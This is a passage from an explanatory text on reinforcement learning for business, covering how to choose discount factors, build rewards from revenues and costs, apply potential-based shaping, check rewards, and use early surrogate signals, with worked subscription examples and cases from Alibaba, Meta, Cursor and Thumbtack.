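Training at γ = 0.9 gains $14.3 when scored at that γ but loses $167.1 of true value per subscriber. At 0.95, the scores are less than 60% of the true values, but training still produces the right policy, so the firm loses nothing. The training γ is therefore best treated like a learning rate, and the firm can try several values as long as it compares the resulting policies at the γ that finance supplied.

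### The weight that most code leaves out

Even with the right γ, common policy-gradient code doesn't follow the gradient of J. The REINFORCE update credits each action with the return of the whole run. Rewards from before the action average out, because the action can't affect them. What remains for the action at step t is γ^t G_t, where

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

is the return measured from step t. The true gradient is therefore

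∇J = E[ Σ γ^t G_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

Most implementations, including the REINFORCE objective in Liu and colleagues' toolkit, keep the discounting inside G_t but drop the γ^t in front of it. A practical reason to drop it is that at γ = 0.99, an agent trained with the correct formula would learn almost nothing from what happens after the first thousand steps.

Omitting the discount weight matters when the same parameters control early and late decisions. Suppose one parameter raises the chance of an offer to both new and long-standing subscribers, and a small increase in it loses $10 in month 0 and gains $20 in month 100. J weights the gain by 0.99^100 = 0.366, so the net effect is −10 + 7.3 = −$2.7 and the parameter should fall. Without the weight, the common code computes −10 + 20 = +$10 and raises the parameter. If the two groups had separate parameters, the missing weight would change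 only how fast each was learned.

*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) proves that the direction this code follows is not the gradient of any function. It also gives an example in which following that direction leads to the worst possible policy, by both the discounted and the undiscounted sum of rewards. A firm may still have reason to prefer equal weights, because its customers joined at different times and one in month 100 matters as much today as one who has just signed up. But it can't assume that training raises J, and should measure J separately. When γ = 1, the missing weight equals one and the problem disappears.

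### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

Some processes have no obvious discount factor. A warehouse that reorders stock every day runs indefinitely, and the cost of capital over one day is negligible. The natural objective is then the *average reward* per step,

g(π) = lim (1/T) E[ r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1} ] as T grows without limit

For a single subscriber, the average reward can't distinguish Hold from Send, because everyone leaves eventually and the average is zero under both. It can distinguish them if the service has a fixed number of places and fills each vacancy at a cost of c dollars. A place then earns 20 − 0.02c dollars a month under Hold and 25 − 0.04c under Send, so Send is better if a replacement costs less than $250. The ranking depends on whether the firm is maximising the value of a subscriber or of a place.

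Discounting also causes a numerical problem in such processes. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) gives the example of two loops, one with rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other with 0, 2, 0, 2, …. Both average 1 per step, but the first is slightly better because its rewards come sooner. At γ = 0.99 their discounted values are 100.5 and 99.5. At γ = 0.9999 they are 10,000.5 and 9,999.5, so a learner has to detect a difference of about 1 between values near 10,000. Schneckenreither's algorithm estimates the average reward separately and learns only the rest of the value. It found the optimal policy in all three test problems, one of which was deciding whom to admit to a queue, whereas standard discounted learning did not.

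The average alone can't distinguish those two loops. A stricter criterion, *Blackwell optimality*, requires a policy to maximise the discounted sum for every γ sufficiently close to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. Any such policy also maximises the average reward.

How close is sufficiently close? Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. They illustrate it with three options:

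- Option 1 pays 1 immediately.
- Option 2 pays 6 after one step and −8 after two, and is worth 6γ − 8γ².
- Option 3 pays 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two, and is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

Option 1 is best for γ below 1/4, option 2 between 1/4 and 1/2, and option 1 again above 1/2. But option 3 ties with option 1 at exactly γ = 3/4, so a solver using that value could return option 3, which isn't Blackwell optimal. The threshold is therefore 3/4. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that the best policy can switch back and forth any number of times as γ rises, so a policy that is best at two values of γ may not be best between them.

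In the subscription example, the Blackwell discount factor is 0.943, and Hold is the Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper bound on this factor for any finite problem, which shows that one can find Blackwell-optimal policies in polynomial time. But the bound is very loose. For the subscription example, which has two states (subscribed and gone), it is about 1 − 10^−37, which rounds to 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic.

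Maximising the discounted sum can even minimise total reward, as in an example from *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024). Moving from state A to state B gives the agent a reward of −1. In B, it can either finish, for a reward of −1, or return to A, for a reward of γ. With γ = 0.99, finishing gives a total reward of −2, while looping forever loses 0.01 per loop, so the total falls without limit. Yet the discounted value is −1.99 for finishing and −1 for looping, because each reward of 0.99 comes one step before the next −1 and exactly offsets it after discounting.

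Raising γ doesn't help in this example, but only because the reward in state B is defined as γ, so it rises too. If that reward is fixed at 0.99, finishing becomes optimal once γ exceeds about 0.9967, as Blackwell's theorem implies. The same problem can arise in a business process that can keep deferring a cost for a small fee, where an agent trained with too low a γ may never pay the cost itself.

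None of this justifies pushing γ towards 1 when a firm has a real cost of capital. Consider spending $100 today to earn an extra 50 cents every month forever, starting next month. Average reward and Blackwell optimality both favour the spending. At a monthly γ of 0.99, the extra income is worth only $49.50 today, so the firm should decline.

### Values in deployed systems

Commercial systems use very different discount factors. The table compares an advertising bidder at Meta, a recommender of newly listed products on Alibaba's marketplace Taobao, a pricing system on Alibaba's retail platform Tmall, and a hotel-pricing system.

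| System | Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight on a reward one week away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's bidder | 0.9998 a minute | about 3.5 days | 13% |
| Taobao's new-product recommender | 0.5 a day | 2 days | 0.8% |
| Tmall pricing | 0.99 a day | 100 days | 93% |
| Hotel pricing | none | set by the episode | not discounted |

Meta's discount factor of 0.9998 per step is closer to 1 than Tmall's 0.99, but its horizon is about a thirtieth as long because its time step is much shorter. None of the three discount factors can be a cost of capital, since even 0.99 a day reduces the value of a dollar one year away to 2.6 cents. They are better understood as choices about how long an action's consequences should count, and presumably about what the algorithm could learn.

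Taobao's value is the most surprising, because the system's stated purpose is to maximise lifetime value. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Lifetime Value in Cold-Start Recommendation* (Ji, Qin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system identifies new products that would sell well if more people saw them. One network learns from the histories of earlier products to predict a new product's future value. Another uses that prediction to score the product, and the system combines this score with the ordinary ranking score. In a live comparison with the existing recommender, page views of new products rose by 8.67% and their merchandise volume by 18.03%.

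With γ = 0.5, however, today and the next two days carry 87.5% of the weight, so "lifetime" value mostly means the first few days. The live result suggests that looking even two days ahead can help, but it doesn't show that two days is the best horizon. The result also covers only new products. Showing them more often leaves less room for established ones, so the gain for the whole marketplace may be much smaller.

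### Language-model agents

For a language model, the designer can define a step as one token, one complete response, or the whole interaction with the user and the tools. At γ = 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer adds almost nothing to the first token's return. If the whole interaction is one step, γ has no effect.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. Episodes have a maximum length, so the sum of rewards stays finite without discounting. Usually the only reward comes at the end, in which case a lower γ only makes a correct answer worth less the longer it takes.

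Lowering the discount factor γ can usefully encourage a model to finish a task in fewer turns. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model receives feedback on whether the number is larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and needs about log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 guesses. With lower values of γ, the model used fewer turns and came closer to that optimum.

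Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, found the opposite on longer tasks. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of applications in which an agent carries out requests through tool calls, with up to 50 turns per attempt. Their method reruns a task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any increase in the share that pass. They trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 model, three times for each setting:

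| Model size | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 | Tasks completed, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

The gains are about 3, 10 and 13 points. The smallest is about the size of the variation between training runs, but the other two are larger.

Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to a *length tax*. At γ = 0.95, each additional turn reduces the credit that earlier turns receive for later rewards by 5%, whether or not the turn was useful. When every attempt at a task succeeded, the shortest one received the highest average credit in more than 90% of cases. The models therefore learned to take fewer turns. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model took 24.1 turns on average instead of 31.2, and its success rate was 9.8% instead of 19.4%.

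Both results make sense once one asks what an extra turn achieves. In the guessing game, a player who keeps narrowing the range will find the number eventually, so extra turns are mostly waste and a preference for short games leads to a better strategy. In AppWorld, an extra turn may be the one that looks up a password or completes the last part of the request. With a single reward at the end, a policy that takes m more turns is better at discount γ only if

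(new success rate) × γ^m > (old success rate)

At γ = 0.95, ten more turns have to raise the success rate by two-thirds, for example from 50% to 84%.

That may not be the whole explanation, because on the hard tasks the extra turns roughly passed this test. Seven more turns shrink the reward by about 30%, but the success rate doubled. The comparison is approximate because the average turn counts include failed attempts. Discounted training therefore seems to have cut more turns than its own objective justified. One likely reason is that habits learned on easy tasks carry over to hard ones. When Ma and colleagues applied the discount only to groups in which every attempt succeeded, the 9-billion-parameter model completed 73.6% of tasks, about halfway between the two main results.

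The choice of discount factor hardly matters when episodes are very short. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems by running code, with at most three turns. Discount factors of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 gave average scores of 45.4%, 45.1%, 46.9% and 46.2%. Ding and colleagues recommend 0.9, but it scored less than one point higher than no discounting, and the scores don't rise or fall steadily with γ.

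A firm that wants its agents to be quick can encourage this more directly by keeping γ = 1 and subtracting the cost of each turn from the reward. If a completed task is worth $5 and a turn costs 2 cents in computing and waiting time, ten more turns cost 20 cents. They are worth taking if they raise the success rate by more than four percentage points.

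## Building the reward from revenues and costs

Subtracting 2 cents a turn from a $5 reward is easy because both figures are in dollars. Most commercial rewards take more work because some effects have no price, some appear in another department's budget, and some of the money in the data would have come in anyway. Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most research uses benchmarks with predefined rewards, whereas in a real application the choice of reward can determine whether the project succeeds.

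### From a list of effects to one number

The first step is to list everything an action changes. For the upgrade offer, that includes the upgrade payments, card fees, refunds, extra support calls, and the months of subscription the service loses when someone leaves.

The next step is to express these effects in one unit, usually dollars. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose this for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Their reward would be the change in expected net profit across everyone a drive affects, with non-financial outcomes priced at what people would pay for them. Even small reductions in the risk of death can be given a dollar value, as the US Department of Transportation did in 2020 using a "value of statistical life" of $11.6 million. Limits that must hold regardless of revenue still belong in a constraint.

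Each amount should enter the reward at the step where the cash moves, so that γ discounts it correctly. The exception is a cost too rare to show up in training, which the designer can include in advance, like the $50 for legal disputes. When an outcome takes months to appear, the reward usually has to use an early signal instead.

Finally, the reward should leave out whatever the policy can't affect. Suppose the finance department allocates $15 of office rent a month to each subscriber. The service pays the same rent if a subscriber leaves. If the reward deducts the $15, Hold scores 5/0.0298 = $167.8 and Send scores 10/0.0496 = $201.6, so the trained policy chooses Send. The deduction makes keeping a subscriber look less valuable than it is, and any allocation above about $12.47 is enough to make Send score higher.

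Omitting the $20 that a subscriber yields each month from the reward would also be a mistake. The offer doesn't change that amount, but it changes how many months the service receives it.

The list should include effects on the firm's other decisions. Rawat describes an Alibaba system that bids for search advertising, with a separate agent for each of a thousand advertisers. When each agent maximised only its own advertiser's purchases, the agents drove up one another's costs, but purchases per unit of spending were still 6.29% higher than under the platform's existing bidding method. When the reward also included the total purchases of all advertisers, the gain was 13.01%.

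### Weights as exchange rates

Facebook's Horizon platform doesn't store a reward. At each step it logs a vector of business metrics, M_t, and the person who starts a training run supplies a vector of weights, w. The reward is

R_t = wᵀM_t = w_1 M_t,1 + w_2 M_t,2 + …

Gauci and colleagues give two reasons for this design. Engineers can try new weights without rebuilding the dataset, and the platform can estimate a new policy's effect on each metric separately. Separate estimates matter because the total reward can rise even when one metric gets much worse.

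Doubling all the weights doubles J for every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. Each ratio is an exchange rate between two metrics. If an interaction has a weight of 1 and a sent notification has a weight of −0.2, the agent will send up to five notifications to gain one interaction. If every weight is in dollars per unit of its metric, the reward is in dollars.

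Facebook used Horizon to decide which push notifications to send. The earlier system predicted the probability of clicks and other interactions, and sent a notification if a weighted sum of these was high enough. It ignored later effects and credited notifications with activity that would have happened without them. The new agent is rewarded for interactions and activity on Facebook, and penalised for each notification it sends. It estimates the long-term value of sending and of dropping each notification, and sends it if the value of sending is higher by a large enough margin.

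Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions for some types of notification, but give no figures. Besides the penalty, a controller also limited volume by adjusting the threshold for sending so that the share of notifications sent stayed close to that of the old system. If the penalty had been too low, the controller would presumably have raised the threshold to compensate. Facebook therefore didn't need to know exactly how much an unwanted notification costs, but it also didn't find out whether the old volume was right.

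### The missing charge in the subscription example

For the subscription service, let the metrics be the base payment, the extra revenue from the offer and the number of offers sent. The team that runs the offers may want credit only for the revenue the offers bring in, which means weights of 0, 1 and 0. The trained agent then always chooses Send, even with the correct γ and a simulator that models departures accurately. This is because a departure reduces the agent's reward only by the revenue from future offers, and never sending an offer gives a reward of zero.

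The missing charge is the future margin that an offer puts at risk. One offer raises the chance of leaving by 0.02. A subscriber who leaves would otherwise have been worth $671.1 next month under Hold, which is 0.99 × 671.1 today. The expected loss is therefore

0.99 × 0.02 × 671.1 = $13.29

against a gain of $5, which gives the same $8.29 loss per offer as before. With this charge, even a method that looks only at the current step (γ = 0) chooses correctly:

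| Weight on base payment | Weight on offer revenue | Weight on offers sent | γ | Score of Hold | Score of Send | Training delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | $671.1 | $504.0 | Hold |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | $0 | $100.8 | Send |
| 0 | 1 | −13.29 | 0 | $0 | −$8.29 | Hold |
| 1 | 1 | −13.29 | 0.99 | $671.1 | $236.1 | Hold |

The charge depends on what the service does afterwards. If it kept sending offers every month, a subscriber would be worth only $504.0 and the charge would be $9.98. That is still more than $5, but if the two amounts were closer, the service would have to recalculate the charge as its policy changed.

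The reward in the last row counts each departure twice, once through the lost payments and once through the charge. Training still produces the right policy here. But if the offer earned $15 instead of $5, Send would be worth 35/0.0496 = $705.6 and would be the better policy. Double counting would reduce its score to $437.7, and training would produce Hold instead.

### When the money is hard to measure

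The standard reward in inventory theory is measured in money. Each day, the firm pays b for every unit of demand it can't meet and h for every unit left over. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that Alibaba doesn't use this reward to manage stock on its Tmall platform because both costs are hard to determine and nobody observes how many customers would have bought a product that was out of stock.

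Alibaba instead combines two metrics that it can measure. The *stockout rate* is the share of days that end with no stock, and the *turnover time* is average end-of-day stock divided by average daily sales. In training, cutting the stockout rate by one percentage point adds about as much reward as cutting the turnover time by two days. Turnover time is a ratio over a whole period, so it doesn't split exactly into daily rewards. Alibaba approximates the split by calculating each order's share from the period between its arrival and that of the next order. Once the system is in operation, managers can change the service and turnover targets, which automatically changes the reward weights.

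An exchange rate of one percentage point of stockouts for two days of stock still implies a price for lost sales. Alibaba's estimate of its savings implies a cost of capital of 3.8% a year. At that rate, holding two more days' worth of stock costs 0.076 of a day's sales per year, while one more percentage point of stockouts affects 3.65 days a year. If capital were the only cost of holding stock, and each stockout lost a full day's sales, the exchange rate would value those lost sales at only about 2% of what the goods cost. That seems low, but stock also incurs storage costs and markdowns, a stockout may last only part of a day, and some customers come back later. Managers can dispute a figure like 2% more easily than "one point for two days".

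Alibaba tested the system in July 2024 on 10% of its imported products, chosen because their stock levels were a problem. The stockout rate of these products fell by 0.83 percentage points and their turnover time by 9.53 days, relative to the changes in other imported products. In April 2025 Alibaba extended the system to all imported and 87% of domestic products. Compared with a simulation of the old methods for that month, turnover time was about one day shorter for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts. The later figures are a better guide to the typical benefit, since the pilot products had unusual room for improvement. Alibaba estimates that it holds 350 million yuan less stock, out of 5 billion, which saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. By October 2025 the system managed every combination of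 product and warehouse, more than one million in total.

Revenue is easy to measure on Tmall, but it depends heavily on how many people visit a product's page, which fluctuates for reasons unrelated to price. *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) therefore rewards the pricing system with each day's revenue divided by the number of unique visitors, or with profit per visitor where the costs are known. This removes much of the noise and makes the effect of price easier to learn.

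For fast-selling everyday goods, revenue per visitor was still too unstable, so they rewarded its change:

r_t = revenue_t / visitors_t − revenue_{t−τ} / visitors_{t−τ}

where τ is the number of days between the two measurements, set to 1 in training. In offline tests, this reward produced better and steadier policies than revenue per visitor itself.

In a 15-day sale, an agent rewarded for profit per visitor priced 500 luxury products while staff priced 2,000 similar ones. Revenue per visitor averaged 0.22 for the agent's products and 0.16 for the staff's, where 1 is the staff's figure on the first day of the sale. The staff often priced below cost and made a loss on average, whereas the agent made a profit. In a separate 30-day test on everyday goods, the year-on-year change in revenue per visitor was about five times as large for the agent's products as for the staff's.

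Dividing by visitors ignores any effect of price on traffic. Suppose a price cut attracts more shoppers from the search results, so that visitors rise from 1,000 to 1,500 while revenue per visitor falls from $2.00 to $1.60. Total revenue rises from $2,000 to $2,400, but the reward falls by 20%. An agent trained on this reward would avoid the cut. The reward also gives a day with 100 visitors as much weight as one with 10,000. Liu and colleagues report their field results per visitor too, so readers can't tell from those results whether the agent's prices kept people away. One solution is to divide by a forecast of visitors made before the agent sets the price. This removes the predictable fluctuations in traffic but still gives the agent credit for visitors that its prices attract.

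For a coding agent, the cost that is hard to measure is the user's impatience. Cursor subtracts a penalty for effort from Composer 2's reward:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

The effort x is a weighted sum of the tokens the model spends on thinking, tool calls, tool outputs and its final message, plus the numbers of tool calls and turns. The constants k and q control the curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. Cursor reasons that users notice extra effort more on a quick request than on one that already takes hundreds of tool calls.

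With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 2(√(1+x) − 1). Two tasks with an effort of 49.5 each receive a total penalty of 24.4, while one task with no effort and one with an effort of 99 receive a total of 18. The penalty therefore favours finishing easy tasks quickly and putting more effort into hard ones. With a fixed penalty per turn, both totals would be the same. Cursor found that such penalties also led the model to develop efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel.

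The firm's computing bill, however, keeps rising with the length of the run, so a run ten times as long costs roughly ten times as much, or more. A firm that pays for the computing should therefore add a linear charge for it and use the curved penalty only for the user's time.

### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Trainers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*. Subscribers rarely leave, for example, so a learner may need many runs to connect a departure with an earlier offer. A shaping reward can give feedback sooner, but most shaping rewards also change which policy is best. If the service added a bonus of more than $8.29 per offer to the agent's reward to encourage it to experiment, sending offers would become optimal.

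*Potential-based* shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run, the added terms are γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0), then γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1), and so on. Everything cancels except −Φ(s_0), and the policy doesn't affect the starting state. Shaping therefore changes J by the same amount for every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. The shaping has to use the same γ as the objective, and if runs can end, Φ must be zero in the final state.

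Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies only if they start from the same distribution of states. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the distributions differ, some choice of Φ reverses the ranking. A firm that tests one policy on new subscribers and another on long-standing ones therefore can't compare the policies by their shaped returns. It is simplest to report results without the shaping, even when the distributions match.

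In the subscription example, let Φ be $671.1 for a current subscriber and zero for one who has left. The average shaped reward for a month is then

Hold: 20 + 0.99 × 0.98 × 671.1 − 671.1 = $0

Send: 25 + 0.99 × 0.96 × 671.1 − 671.1 = −$8.29

These scores match those from the one-step reward with the $13.29 charge. The shaped reward also works at γ = 0.99, where Send scores −8.29/0.0496 = −$167.1, which is exactly how much worse it is than Hold. A rougher guess for Φ would leave the best policy unchanged at γ = 0.99, but might mislead a learner that looks only one step ahead.

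Tmall's difference reward is closely related. Write x_t for revenue per visitor on day t. With τ = 1,

x_t − x_{t−1} = (1 − γ)x_t + [γx_t − x_{t−1}]

The term in brackets is potential-based shaping, with Φ equal to the previous day's revenue per visitor. Over an endless run, the difference reward therefore ranks policies exactly as revenue per visitor does, so it can help only by making learning easier. The rankings can differ if the run ends. In a 30-day episode at γ = 0.99, the last day would have a weight of 0.75 and the other 29 days a combined weight of 0.25, so an agent could score well by lowering revenue per visitor on most days to raise it on the last.

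### Checking a reward before training on it

Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, examining 10 of the publications closely. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
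| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to act, not for outcomes | 13 of 19 publications clearly used shaping, such as rewards for staying in the lane's centre |
| Preference order | A run that people agree is worse but that scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards scored crashing halfway above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The risk at which the reward is indifferent between acting and doing nothing | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
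| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant cases, but one racing car kept to the track's centre and missed the fastest line |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | Passenger comfort is an example of what a designer can omit |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs would overlap |
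| Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process did this |
| Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, discount, time step or ending rule | Only 1 of 10 publications described all of these thoroughly |

Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans crash, and found that under even the most cautious reward, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often would be acceptable. The rewards came from research projects in simulators, one of them a racing game. Mild penalties also have a practical argument in their favour, since an agent that can't yet drive may learn to stay parked if the penalty for crashing is very large. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better policy, or use a low penalty early in training and raise it to its true value later. This keeps the final objective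 separate from what helps the agent learn.

Trial and error can be a reasonable way to adjust a reward. If Cursor sees its model leaving long trains of thought in code comments, and users dislike this, then adding a penalty corrects an omission in the reward. But it is risky to adjust the weights until one algorithm, trained for one length of time, happens to behave well, because the same weights may fail after longer training.

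Muslimani and colleagues turn the preference check into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. An expert ranks some runs, or lotteries over runs, and the designer ranks the same ones by expected return. If P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X the number tied only under the reward and Y the number tied only for the expert, the coefficient is

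(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

which runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (the same ranking).

In their example, a car's reward is 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A drive with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would presumably rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. This is fairly high for a reward that ranks driving above parking whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. The coefficient counts every pair equally, so it helps to check which pairs the rankings disagree on as well as how many.

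In a user study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water on a small grid. They could see an expert's ranking of 12 runs. Without the coefficient, they picked the reward function that trained better policies 65% of the time. Showing the coefficient raised this to 93%, and adding a chart of the rankings raised it to 95%. They also reported a lower mental workload. The study is good evidence that people struggle to judge a reward by reading its formula, but weaker evidence that the coefficient would help a company, because the "expert" ranking came from the same metric that later judged the policies. Real experts are less consistent, and ranking the runs takes time that the study didn't count.

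Two of the checks quickly show that the subscription service's offer-only reward is flawed. The preference check can compare a subscriber who receives no offers and stays for 24 months with one who receives an offer and leaves after the first month. The first is worth $428.6 and the second $25, and everyone at the firm would prefer the first. The offer-only reward gives the first $0 and the second $5, so it ranks the second higher.

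The risk check is to work out the largest increase in a subscriber's chance of leaving that would be acceptable in return for $5. With the full cash reward, this is about three-quarters of a percentage point, the same break-even as before, and a manager can judge whether it sounds right. With the offer-only reward, any increase is acceptable, so the agent would send the offer even if every subscriber who received it left.

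## Finding an early signal for value that arrives late

The subscription service's full cash reward is correct but slow. Suppose the service assigns new subscribers to Hold or Send at random and adds up the cash from each group, without discounting. After n months, the average per subscriber enrolled is

Hold: 20 × (1 − 0.98^n) / 0.02

Send: 25 × (1 − 0.96^n) / 0.04

| Months since enrolment | Cash under Hold | Cash under Send | Still subscribed, Hold | Still subscribed, Send |
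|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.0 | $25.0 | 98% | 96% |
| 3 | $58.8 | $72.0 | 94% | 88% |
| 12 | $215.3 | $242.1 | 78% | 61% |
| 26 | $408.6 | $408.8 | 59% | 35% |
| 27 | $420.4 | $417.4 | 58% | 33% |
| 60 | $702.4 | $571.0 | 30% | 9% |

Send stays ahead for 26 months and falls behind in month 27. A manager who ended the test after a year would see Send ahead by 12% and adopt it. Churn would reveal the problem in the first month. With 2,000 subscribers in each group, about 40 would leave under Hold and 80 under Send, a gap of nearly four standard errors.

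But churn alone can't replace the cash reward, because the service could cut churn by giving the product away. The service needs a way to estimate long-run value from early signals, such as churn and the first few payments.

### The surrogate index

An early signal that stands in for a later outcome is called a *surrogate*. A clinical trial, for example, may measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues proposed combining several surrogates into a single estimate, the *surrogate index*. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, describe the general procedure:

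1. Take historical records that include the late outcome, and fit a model that predicts it from each customer's characteristics x and early signals s.
2. Run the new policy for a short time and record x and s.
3. Average the model's predictions over the customers in the short test.

According to the subscription service's records, a subscriber who stays until next month is worth $671.1 from then on. After a one-month test, the index is $671.1 for Hold and $662.9 for Send, which is also the value of one month of offers followed by Hold. Using the index, the service picks the right policy 26 months earlier than it would by counting cash. However, the loss from Send is only $8.3 per subscriber when measured by the index, while the true loss is $167.1. Even after a twelve-month test, the measured loss would be only about $76.

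The index is wrong because it relies on a condition called *surrogacy*. Once we know x and s, the action must tell us nothing more about the late outcome r:

r ⊥ a | x, s

The action must affect the outcome only through the early signals, and here it doesn't. The subscribers in the historical records who stayed for a month received no offers afterwards, while those in the Send group keep receiving them and leave sooner. A subscriber who is still subscribed after one month is therefore worth $671.1 in the historical records but $504.0 in the Send group.

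Saito and colleagues split the expected outcome into two parts:

expected outcome = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s)

The *surrogate effect* g is the value predicted from the early signals, and the *action effect* h is the difference between that prediction and the true value. For a subscriber who is still there after a month of Send, g is $671.1 and h is −$167.1, which add up to $504.0. Using this sum gives 25 + 0.99 × 0.96 × 504.0 = $504.0, the correct value. Surrogacy is the special case in which h is zero.

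Saito and colleagues propose an estimator that allows for both effects. It reweights the historical records to match the early signals the new policy would produce, and uses a regression to estimate the action effect. The estimate is unbiased if surrogacy holds, or if the regression estimates the differences between actions correctly. But a regression can learn those differences only for actions in the records, so it wouldn't help a service that has never sent an offer.

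In the example the index at least ranks the policies correctly, but it may not always do so. If the service gave new subscribers a three-month discount, more of them would probably still be subscribed after three months. The index would value each one like a past subscriber who had stayed at full price, even though many might leave when the discount ended.

### Signals that predict the outcome without causing it

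Suppose a similar service earns $20 a month from every subscriber but has two kinds of subscriber. Keen ones open the app every week and have a 1% chance of leaving each month. Lukewarm ones rarely open it and have a 3% chance. At a monthly γ of 0.99, a keen subscriber is worth $1,005 and a lukewarm one $504, so a model fitted to the records would predict $501 more from a subscriber who opens the app every week. Now the service sends reminders, and the lukewarm subscribers start opening the app every week, but they like it no better and still have a 3% chance of leaving each month. The model's prediction rises by $501 for each of them, but the service earns nothing extra.

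In this example, app opens predict value because enthusiasm causes both. A signal works as a reward only if *improving* it raises the outcome. Comparing actions is more informative about this than comparing customers, which can't establish it.

Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, recommend this kind of check for *delayed-feedback bandits*, which choose between messages long before anyone knows whether the recipient will buy. The check is whether ranking the messages by average early signal gives the same order as ranking them by average final conversion rate.

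In one simulation, the early signal was the true outcome plus a bonus, and the worst messages got the largest bonus. Across users, the signal correlated with the outcome at +0.77, because users who converted scored higher whichever message they received. Across messages, the rank correlation was −1. A policy that maximised the signal therefore chose the worst message and did 50% worse than choosing at random.

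Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in push notifications at the online marketplace Thumbtack, where they work. The system's reward was a same-day signal that correlated with conversion across users, but across about five messages its rank correlation with 30-day conversion was roughly −0.8. The correlation became positive when they measured the signal over a longer window. Two unrelated rankings of five messages would produce a correlation of −0.8 or lower about one time in 15, so the result is a warning rather than proof, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

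Thumbtack then ran a new test with a reward chosen by this method. Data from randomly assigned messages suggested that a one-day reward would again have favoured messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. But the new system had no detectable effect on the main business metric. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages, which performed similarly in the segment that produces most conversions. They didn't randomise which reward the system used, so the test didn't measure the value of choosing a better reward.

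A signal can also favour the best policy but appear too rarely to learn from. In another simulation, Lee and colleagues compared two rewards with the same best policy, one observed after every message and the other after only 10% of them. Training on the complete log led to the best policy with either reward, so the two scored equally in an ordinary offline estimate. When the bandit learned one message at a time, the frequent reward was up to 50 percentage points ahead early on. Delay also slows learning. When the reward took 14 days to arrive, the simulated bandit hadn't settled on a policy within 60 days.

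Designers can sometimes make a signal more frequent without changing its direction. In the second Thumbtack test, adding a component based on users' sessions roughly tripled the share of users who produced any signal, and the resulting policy stayed the same.

### Recommenders that aim at a later outcome

Several steps separate a recommendation from a profit: the early signal, the later behaviour it stands for, the revenue from that behaviour, and the costs. Published tests of recommenders usually measure only the first one or two.

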